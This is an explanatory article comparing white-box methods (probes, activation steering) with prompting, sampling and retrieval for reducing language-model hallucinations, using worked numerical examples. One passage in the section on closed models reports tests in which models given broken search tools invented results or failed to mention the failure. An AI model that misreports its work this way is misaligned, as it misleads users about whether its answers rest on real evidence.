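# How much access to a language model's internals improves factuality over prompting and sampling

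## What does access to a model's internals mean, and how is factuality measured?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything before it. Its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or if its source does not support it. Factuality is the degree to which a model's statements agree with the facts.

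Some methods for reducing false answers require only the ability to send prompts and read replies, which any chatbot user has. The user can reword the question, ask the model to check its answer, or ask several times and compare the replies. Other methods read or change the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, which requires access to the weights, the learned numbers that define the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so outsiders can use these methods only on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. How much access to the weights improves factuality depends on what the internal numbers contain and on what counts as an improvement.

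### From tokens to activations to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A look-up table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, every layer has two parts. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mix of it. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately and adds its own result:

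new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector that a layer computes at a given token is called an activation, or hidden state. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family, lists the 8-billion-parameter version as having 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The hidden states for each token therefore contain about 131,000 numbers (32 times 4,096). For a ten-token answer they contain about 1.3 million, but the user sees only the ten tokens.

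To choose the next token, the model takes the last layer's vector at the last position, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software can then take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers, and several black-box methods use this variation. The probability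 of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

Activations in a language model's earlier layers can hold usable information in a form that the output does not display. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a small linear correction for each layer of eight open models, so that they could read a next-token prediction from the middle of the network. The token that the model finally favours already ranked first at about 20% of positions near the start of the network, and at about 35% by the end of a first phase that took up roughly a fifth of the layers. Without the correction, they could read almost nothing from the same vectors until the last layers. These results concern only the next word, so it would take separate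 evidence to show that one can also read off whether the finished sentence is true.

### Levels of access

Black-box access means the user can only send prompts and read text outputs. With gray-box access, the user can also see the probabilities the model gave its output tokens. With white-box access, the user can read and change weights and activations during a run.

| Access | What it adds | Typical methods |
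|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and text replies | Better prompts; asking the model how confident it is; agreement among several sampled answers; checking the reply against retrieved documents |
| Gray-box | Probabilities of output tokens | Probability of the answer; spread of the token probabilities; probability of the word "True" when the model judges its own answer |
| White-box | Weights and activations | Probes (small classifiers trained on activations); sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a few active, more interpretable features); steering (changing activations during generation) |

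Access at the middle level, which includes token probabilities, varies by provider. In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) say that commercial interfaces commonly expose token probabilities, but they also call gray-box methods impractical for many commercial models behind restricted interfaces.

Authors also define the levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts access to some inner activations as gray-box and reserves white-box for access to the full system, including gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Papers on hallucination disagree even more about how to classify semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread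 across the groups. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, classes it as gray-box. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) and *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors, class it as white-box, along with everything else that needs token probabilities. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) treats even token log-probabilities as black-box signals.

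Semantic entropy has two versions that require different access. The original weights each group of answers by the probabilities of its members. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a discrete version that uses the fraction of answers in each group, so it needs only text. The label should depend on what the calculation uses, so the original is gray-box and the discrete version is black-box. This distinction matters because a reported advantage for "white-box methods" may rest on token probabilities that some closed interfaces provide to every customer.

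### Detecting, changing, training

Researchers put internals to three uses, and success at one guarantees little about the others.

In detection, the model answers as usual, and a probe or similar tool uses its activations to score how likely the answer is to be false. This doesn't change the answer, so even a perfect detector reduces false answers only if someone acts on the score, by withholding the answer, looking up the facts, or choosing another sample.

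Steering changes the answer while the model generates it. It usually adds a fixed vector to the activations at one or more layers, often one that points from the model's activations on false statements towards those on true ones. This alters the input to every later layer and shifts the token probabilities. Evaluators have to examine the text the model generates, including anything else the vector has changed, because steering produces no score to evaluate.

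A developer can also use internal signals in training, for instance by rewarding answers that a probe rates as true. After that training, nobody needs to read the model's activations, so customers of a closed model could benefit from white-box work that only its developer can do.

### False about the world, or unsupported by a document

Whether an answer is false depends on what you check it against. The benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with questions about the Summer Olympics. In one example, a user in late 2024 asks when the latest Games took place, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 replies with the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is out of date, and therefore wrong about the world, but it agrees with what the model learned. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took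 place according to that document. Answering "Paris" would be true of the world but would still be a failure, because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" only for output that conflicts with the training data or the input, and treat factuality as a separate problem. Other researchers also count factual errors as hallucinations. This wider sense is convenient for comparing methods, provided one says which check each test used. The narrower sense is older, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summaries then extended it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a correct one.

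The datasets reflect these choices. RAGTruth is a collection of model answers based on supplied passages. Human annotators marked the spans that conflict with the passage or lack support in it, so a true sentence can be labelled "hallucinated". Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of model uncertainty on RAGTruth and on questions that models must answer from memory. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely with the task and the model, and was often weak. A detector's score on supplied documents therefore doesn't show whether it works on facts recalled from training. Better agreement with a document also doesn't necessarily mean better factuality, because the document may be wrong.

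### Counting answers and ranking them

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 25 falsely, and declines 15. Its accuracy is 60% and its abstention rate is 15%. Its hallucination rate is 25% of all questions, or 29% of the 85 it attempted, so readers have to check which denominator a paper uses. If some method makes the model more cautious, it might answer 55 correctly and 10 falsely, and decline 35. Its hallucination rate would then fall from 25% to 10% of all questions, but its accuracy would also fall, from 60% to 55%. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention prevents false content without adding any factual knowledge. A lower hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

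Detectors need a different measure because they produce scores, not answers. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of false answers from true ones.

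Suppose a detector gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. There are six pairs of one false and one true answer. The false answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three true ones, and the false answer at 0.4 scores higher than the true ones at 0.1 and 0.3 but not the one at 0.5. The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

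AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. Using the detector also requires a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show which one to choose. A threshold of 0.35 catches both false answers but also flags a true one, while 0.6 flags no true answers but misses one of the false ones.

Rare errors make this worse. If 50 of 1,000 answers are false, a detector whose threshold catches 80% of the false answers and flags 20% of the true ones will flag 40 false answers and 190 true ones, so more than four in five of its warnings are mistaken. If 500 of the answers were false, the same detector at the same threshold would give 400 correct warnings and 100 mistaken ones, with the same AUROC. For such imbalances, Agnimo and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which depends on the share of flagged answers that are false. They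 also test answer length alone as a detector. If counting tokens works about as well as a sophisticated score, the score may be measuring little besides length.

### What TruthfulQA measures

Steering experiments rely heavily on one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot could cause arthritis, and its largest version answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The researchers call such answers imitative falsehoods, which the model gives because they are common in its training text. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, then wrote 380 more without testing them. The benchmark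 therefore measures how well a model avoids repeating popular misconceptions, and it does little to test whether a model invents facts, such as the author of an obscure book.

In the free-form version, the model writes a full sentence and people judge it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always answering "No comment". The judges therefore also rate whether each answer is informative. The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. The human participant reached 94% and 87%. Because human judges are expensive, Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to judge truth, and it agreed with the human judges 90 to 96% of the time on models outside its training set.

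The model writes nothing in the multiple-choice version. The researcher takes a list of true and false reference answers, computes the probability that the model assigns to each, and reports the share that falls on the true ones. If two true answers have probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 and two false ones 0.03 and 0.04, the score is 0.03 out of 0.10, or 0.3. Calculating it takes token probabilities, which puts it out of reach of a user who sees only text, and abstention plays no part in it. More awkwardly, a method can raise this score by moving probability among sentences that the model would never have written, and leave its actual answers as false as before. A gain on the multiple-choice version is weak evidence about free-form answers until somebody has tested those as well. (Bang and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated by now, because its questions have entered training data.)

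### What a fair comparison requires

The gain from access is the difference in factuality between the best method that uses a model's internals and the best method that does not, when both use the same model, the same labels and similar amounts of compute. If any of these conditions is not met, the difference also reflects something other than access.

A fair comparison uses the best available method on both sides. Showing that a steered model beats the same model under a bare prompt is weak evidence for steering, since a well-chosen instruction takes almost no effort to add. The comparison also has to account for labels, which is easier to overlook. Most probes are supervised, meaning they are trained on answers already marked true or false, while sampling consistency (agreement among several answers to the same prompt) needs no labels. When a probe wins, its advantage may come from the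 labels rather than from access to the model's internals. Belikova and Rykov note that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on data like its training data but less able to transfer to other data.

Methods without white-box access can also use labels. Wilson and Akrout train a detector that sees only text. They use a separate embedding model to turn each answer's tokens into vectors, then fit one linear model to how the vectors evolve in accurate answers and another to how they evolve in hallucinated ones. The detector classifies a new answer as hallucinated if the second model predicts its vectors sufficiently better than the first does. For one dataset of summaries, they fitted the models on 2,000 labelled entries. A fair test would give text-only methods the same labels as the probe.

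Probes usually need less computation than sampling. A probe reuses activations from a run the model had to make anyway, whereas a sampling method may need five or ten additional answers. Comparisons that allow many samples can make sampling look better than it would with the same amount of computation as a probe, while those that allow only two or three can understate how well it works.

Few papers meet all the conditions, partly because each new detector was introduced with its own models and data. According to Li and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT, a sampling method, was first tested on biographies written by GPT-3. SAPLMA, an early probe, was first tested on true and false statements with two small open models, and semantic entropy on question-answering datasets with models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. The difference between two of these published scores is therefore not an estimate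 of the value of access. Nobody outside OpenAI could have compared SelfCheckGPT with a probe of GPT-3 on the original biographies, because the activations behind them were never available.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of scoring a model's answers to factual questions. The researchers used three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book or which company made a given vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. Three of the scores used only token probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth score used the model's internals, through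 a linear probe on its hidden states.

Their measure, which resembles AUROC within a single question, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, one question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Two correct and four incorrect candidates made eight pairs, of which answer probability ordered three correctly, the "True" score five, and the probe all eight. Over all questions, the probe beat the best of the other scores by a relative 40% on average, with margins from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

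The advantage shrank when the scores were used to select an answer. Choosing the top-scoring candidate among the 1,000 samples gave 23.7% accuracy with the probe and 22.3% with answer probability, against 21.2% for greedy decoding. A majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer and needs only text, reached 22.0%. This comparison left out the "True" score, the strongest of the three outside scores at ranking. All three outside scores in the ranking test use token probabilities, so the 40% advantage measures the step from gray-box to white-box access. For a user who sees only text, the relevant comparison is with the majority vote, which was 1.7 points less accurate than the probe. The probe was also trained on labelled answers to a separate set of about 2,000 questions, while the other scores used no training. Some of its lead may therefore come from the labels, but the study did not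 measure how much by testing a trained detector without access to hidden states.

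## What can prompting and sampling achieve through a closed interface?

Majority voting, which came within two points of the probe when Gekhman and colleagues used both to select answers, is one of many methods open to a user with black-box access. Most of these methods draw out information already in the model, by repeating the question, wording it differently or prompting the model to check its answer. A few add outside evidence, such as a web page. Reading activations might replace repeated questioning, but it can't replace outside evidence, because activations hold only what training and the prompt put into them.

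The methods also differ widely in price. This table counts the calls a user pays for beyond the one that produces the ordinary answer.

| Method | What the user does | Extra calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention instruction | Tells the model to decline when unsure | None |
| Worked examples | Puts sample questions and good answers in the prompt | None, but a longer prompt |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | None, or 1 |
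| Chain-of-verification | Has the model write and answer *n* questions about its draft | 2 to 2 + 2*n* |
| Majority vote | Takes the most frequent of *k* answers | *k* − 1 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Compares each sentence with 20 new samples | 20, plus about 160 yes/no calls in the most accurate version |
| Semantic entropy | Groups 10 samples by meaning and measures their spread | 10, plus up to 90 short comparisons |
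| Second model as checker | Compares 10 samples from each of two models | 10 to each model |
| Search or retrieval | Supplies documents | None if they go into the first prompt, 1 to check a finished answer; plus the search |

### Instructions, examples and stated confidence

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to say it doesn't know when it isn't sure. This works against a habit of guessing. In a September 2025 post quoted in Futurism's *Lie With A Smile*, OpenAI argued that most evaluations encourage this habit by rewarding guessing over admitting uncertainty.

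Abstaining more often can greatly reduce a model's false answers with little loss of correct ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% falsely. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and only 26% falsely, apparently because it declined about half the questions. Since the two models were trained differently, the comparison doesn't show how much abstention a user can get through prompting.

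Training hasn't solved the problem either. AbstentionBench tests whether models decline questions that are underspecified or have no answer. GPT-5-thinking, the larger GPT-5 reasoning model, declined 53% of the questions it should have, while its predecessor, o3, declined 44%.

Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, needs no extra calls, but someone has to supply correct answers, so it is a light form of supervision. Its effect on factual accuracy is hard to separate from its effect on format. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested models on questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. They scored the replies by F1, which combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model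 found. Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 0.39 with examples, while Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0.20 without any. But these are different models, and the chat model tended to add extraneous text, so the gap may have little to do with knowledge. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the chat model's prompt lowered its score to 0.17.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is, either in the same reply or in a second call. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, using biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people with little online coverage. They extracted 150 claims and asked the model whether each was likely to be true. Comparing several new answers separated true claims from false ones better than the model's replies did.

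The question can also be asked indirectly, by putting words of doubt or certainty into the model's answer and checking whether the content changes. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), a model gave 1839 as the birth year of the plaintiff in an 1892 patent case, but gave 1845 when its answer had to begin "I am not sure but it could be". The correct year was 1813. Asked when Leeds stopped being called Elmet, the model correctly gave the 7th century both times. The method needs only one extra call, but these examples are hand-picked, and an answer can also stay the same because the model has firmly learned a mistake.

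### Having the model check its own draft

Chain-of-verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, has four steps. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In their illustration, a model asked for politicians born in New York lists Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out. The model could produce the right fact but didn't use it when writing the first list.

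The number of extra calls depends on how strictly the user separates the steps. The least strict version makes two, one to write and answer the verification questions and another to revise the draft. A model with its draft in the prompt tends to repeat the draft's mistakes, so stricter versions leave the draft out when the model answers the questions, either all in one call or each in a separate call. The strictest version also adds a call per question to compare the new answer with the draft, which brings the total to 12 extra calls for five questions.

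On 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city, the share of correct names in Llama 65B's answers rose from 17% to 36%. Most of this gain came from deleting names. The method removed most of the wrong names, which fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer on average, but also about a third of the right ones, which fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The result was better on the questions with several short answers, where the model found more of the correct answers and made fewer mistakes, raising F1 from 0.39 to 0.48.

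These are old results on a model that is weak by current standards, but the method's main limit doesn't depend on the model. If the model has learned something false, it will probably repeat it when it answers the verification question. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for engineering, where answers depend on detailed and often updated information, and therefore combines the procedure with document retrieval.

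### Asking the same question several times

Sampling methods assume that if a model has learned a fact well, most of the probability should fall on one answer, and repeated samples should agree. If it hasn't, the probability should spread over many plausible answers, and the samples should differ. Majority voting uses this agreement to choose an answer, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use it to score one.

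*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the idea to long passages. The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They then drew 20 more samples from each biography's prompt. In the most accurate version of the method, a language model reads one sentence and one new sample and answers yes or no to whether the sample supports the sentence. The share of "no" answers is the sentence's hallucination score. A biography has about eight sentences, so checking it against 20 samples takes about 160 calls. A version that needs less compute replaces these calls with a small classifier that estimates whether two texts contradict each other.

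About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so random guessing would score 73.0 out of 100 on the area under the precision–recall curve. The yes/no version scored 93.4 and the classifier version 92.5, while the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Sampling through a black-box interface beat these gray-box measures, at least on this text. The margin was wider on a harder task, which was to find the seriously wrong sentences in biographies that were not complete inventions. Guessing scored 29.7 on that task, the best token-probability measure 38.9, and the yes/no version 53.2.

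Users may not need all 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues' yes/no scores for whole biographies correlated with human ratings at 0.78 using 20 samples and 0.76 using four. Even so, Wilson and Akrout consider the fees and delay of repeated calls barriers to using such methods in real time, so their detector works from a single reply.

### Semantic entropy

Two samples can give the same answer in different words, which is why semantic entropy groups them by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024, and its discrete version works as follows:

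1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Compare the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. A language model or a small classifier can judge this.
3. Take the share of answers in each group as the probability *p* of that meaning.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where the sum runs over the groups.

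Suppose a user asks five times for the capital of France and gets "Paris" three times, "Lyon" once and "Marseille" once. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 ≈ 0.95 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. For five answers, semantic entropy ranges from zero, when all have the same meaning, to ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, when all have different meanings. Suppose the three correct answers had read "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". A measure that compared exact wording would treat all five answers as different and return 1.61, while semantic entropy would still return 0.95 because those three answers have the same meaning.

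Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples per question, plus one answer at low randomness to represent the model's best attempt. Their method groups answers by meaning and compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so it needs more comparisons when the samples disagree more. If all ten samples mean different things, there are 45 pairs to compare in both directions, or up to 90 checks.

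"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six open models on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, it had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, against 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. These scores used token probabilities, but a discrete version that only counts the answers in each group performed about as well. GPT-4 required the discrete version because its interface did not expose token probabilities at the time of the experiment. The method can flag a correct answer if it groups the samples wrongly. For example, when a model gave the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes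 as 1 October 1998, the method put the two dates in separate groups.

More seriously, if the model wrongly answers "Lyon" all five times, there is one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is zero, just as it would be for five correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which they call confabulations. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data. The popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA are of this second type.

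*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistent error by Llama 3 70B. Asked ten times who first sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", the model answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. The discrete semantic entropy of those answers is only 0.33 nats, out of a possible 2.30 for ten samples, and a majority vote would pick the wrong singer. Consistent errors like this one leave the most room for methods that read internals to help, provided that activations still distinguish true answers from false ones when the sampled answers do not.

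### How much room is left in self-consistency

Xue and colleagues estimated how much better consistency methods could get. For each question, they drew ten answers and had a classifier score how strongly each one entails each of the others, which gives a ten-by-ten table. Semantic entropy and the average disagreement between samples are both formulas that turn this table into a single score, as are several more elaborate methods. To learn the best formula from data, the researchers trained a small neural network on tables labelled by whether the model's answer was false. They treated its AUROC on new samples as an approximate ceiling for every method of this type.

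The comparison covered Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, each on two sets of questions. In all six cases, the best existing formula did almost as well as the trained network. Labels therefore add little when the only input is a table of agreement, so giving a consistency method the same labels as a probe would hardly improve it.

The ceiling is lower than the limit of black-box access, though. The network's only input was how well the samples agreed, not the question or the wording of the answers. A detector trained on the text itself, such as Wilson and Akrout's, uses information that the network lacked. The network also had only two layers, so a better one might find patterns that it missed. The best formula differed from case to case, so a user would need some labelled answers to choose it. The models tested are old and the answers were short. Xue and colleagues expect the same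 pattern in longer texts but didn't test it.

### A second model as checker

To get past the ceiling, Xue and colleagues also drew ten answers from a second model and measured how well the two models agreed. For the song, the second model, Mixtral, named Chris Rea all ten times, which exposed the error even though Mixtral is generally the weaker model.

If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, sending every question to both adds ten times the original computation. The researchers therefore called the second model only when the first model's self-consistency was neither very high nor very low. With Llama 3 70B as the checker, they measured the largest gain in AUROC over self-consistency alone, and the share of questions that had to go to the checker to keep most of that gain.

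| Questions | Largest AUROC gain | Sent to checker for 70% of the gain | Sent to checker for 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

A gain of 0.07 to 0.10 is large for this field, about as large as the step from ordinary to semantic entropy. The savings are modest, since keeping nearly all of the gain still requires sending about three-quarters or more of the questions to the second model. The method also skips the check when the first model's answers agree strongly, so it can miss errors that the first model repeats consistently. A strict limit on checks would leave cases like the song question unchecked, because nine of its ten answers matched.

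Using a second model is intermediate between eliciting the first model's knowledge and consulting outside evidence. The second model may contain knowledge that the first lacks, but it also learned from text, probably much of the same text. If both models learned the same misconception, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is true.

### Search and retrieval

With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents or the web and puts the relevant passages into the prompt, either before the model answers, so that it can draw on them, or afterwards, to check the answer against them. In an early test in *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul and colleagues kept the yes/no procedure but replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86, and the score on the harder task of finding serious errors rose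 from 53.2 to 65.3, with a twentieth of the yes/no calls.

*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two families of methods for scoring the answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B gave to six sets of questions. One family used the model's own token probabilities, agreement among its samples, or its activations. The other searched Wikipedia and judged the same answers against what it found. For Llama, the best method from the first family won on four of the six sets. For Qwen, each family won on three.

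The two families made different mistakes. When a method misjudged an answer, another method from the same family was right about 50% of the time, while a method from the other family was right 63% of the time. Combining the families often helped. On Natural Questions with Llama, a token-probability measure had an AUROC of 0.74 and a search-based check had 0.75, while averaging their scores gave 0.82. Su and colleagues describe such combinations as consistently better, but their results include exceptions. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the search-based check did no better than guessing with Llama (0.49), and averaging it with the token-probability measure lowered the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.54.

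Search-based checks fail mostly when the search doesn't find the relevant evidence. Llama or Qwen correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in the Grinch film, but the check marked the answer as false because the search found no passage about her. In another case, the search found nothing about who wrote the theme from *S.W.A.T.*, and the check accepted the wrong composer. One remedy is to withhold judgment when evidence is missing. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a discussion of medical use, recommends retrieval from approved sources partly because it makes refusal safer when there is no evidence. Su and colleagues also tested a system that uses the search result when there is one and the model's own uncertainty when there isn't.

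That fallback suggests that white-box methods can complement search but not replace it. A model can be confidently wrong because its training data were wrong, and Su and colleagues note that internal signals alone often miss such errors. A probe might reveal that a model is unsure who won an election held after its training ended, and so prompt a search or a refusal, but no reading of the activations could reveal the winner. White-box methods therefore compete with sampling, self-checking and stated confidence, which also try to use information the model already holds.

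### Search and extended reasoning in closed models

Most of the experiments so far used open or outdated models. For recent closed models, the main evidence comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking and o3, with and without web search, on detailed questions about concepts and objects from the LongFact benchmark and on requests for biographies from the FActScore benchmark. A separate copy of o3 with web access split each answer into claims and checked them. Two charts published with the system card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims that were false.

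| Questions | GPT-5-thinking, no search | GPT-5-thinking, search | o3, no search | o3, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search removed about three-quarters of the false claims from biographies for both models, but only 24 to 43% of those on LongFact. Outside evidence helped most where the models' memory was weakest. Training mattered even more in these tests, since GPT-5-thinking without search made fewer false claims than o3 with search on all three sets. These rates are a limited measure of factuality because they count only the claims a model makes, so a vague answer can score well, and because an OpenAI model checked the claims.

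Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before replying, has a less consistent record. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports false-claim rates of 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking and 9.6% for GPT-5-main, the family's faster model, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with search available. The reasoning model also made more correct claims per reply, 7.2 against 5.9, so its lower rate did not come from saying less. In the previous generation, however, the reasoning model o3 and the faster GPT-4o had nearly equal rates, 12.7% and 12.9%. The models in each pair were developed separately, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. Small differences are also hard to trust because the automatic grader agreed with human judges on only 75% of claims.

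More recent figures are less detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest improvement at the lowest reasoning settings. The newer model may therefore depend less on long reasoning to get its facts right. The test somewhat favours new models, because OpenAI built it from cases where older ones had failed.

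Search reduces errors only when it works, and a user of a closed model may not notice when it doesn't. OpenAI gave GPT-5-thinking and o3 browsing tasks with deliberately broken tools. It judged 11% of GPT-5-thinking's replies and 61% of o3's deceptive, for example because they contained invented results. In a similar test in 2026, with search unavailable and reasoning at its maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When search fails, an answer that seems to rest on outside evidence may come entirely from the model's memory, and a user who sees only text has to check the cited pages to find out.

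## How does changing a model's activations make its answers more truthful?

A user who has a model's weights can change the network's computation, which prompting and sampling leave alone. This might help with errors that the model repeats in almost every sample, such as the singer that Llama 3 70B got wrong nine times out of ten. The hope is that the activations behind a false answer often still contain information about the true one, and that a well-chosen change will lead the model to give the true answer.

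### Finding a truthful direction and adding it

The best-known method of this kind is inference-time intervention, or ITI, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed on LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's first open models. It works on attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head gathers its own mix of information from the current and earlier tokens. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all, and each head produces 128 numbers per token. ITI changes only 48 of these heads. It works as follows:

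1. Take questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, together with its true and false reference answers. Run the model on each question followed by one of the answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on answers it has not seen.
3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes.
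4. For each selected head, compute the average output on true answers and on false ones. The vector from the false average to the true one, rescaled to length 1, is the head's truthful direction, θ. Measure the standard deviation of the head's outputs along this direction, σ.
5. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every token. The number α sets the strength, and the researchers used values of 15 to 20.

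The attention block then updates the vector *x* at each position to

*x* + Σ *Q*(*h* + ασθ),

where the sum runs over the heads in the layer, *h* is a head's normal output, and *Q* is the matrix that turns its 128 numbers into an update to the full 4,096-number vector. For heads outside the selected 48, the added term is zero.

Suppose a head produced only two numbers, averaging (0.50, 0.40) on true answers and (0.38, 0.24) on false ones. The difference is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, so θ is (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 0.1 and α is 15, ITI adds 15 × 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), and an output of (0.4, 0.3) becomes (1.3, 1.5). The added vector has length 1.5, more than seven times the distance between the two averages, so ITI pushes the few heads it changes far outside their usual range.

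The added vector is the same for every token and every question, so a developer can store it in the model as a constant. Steering then requires almost no extra computation.

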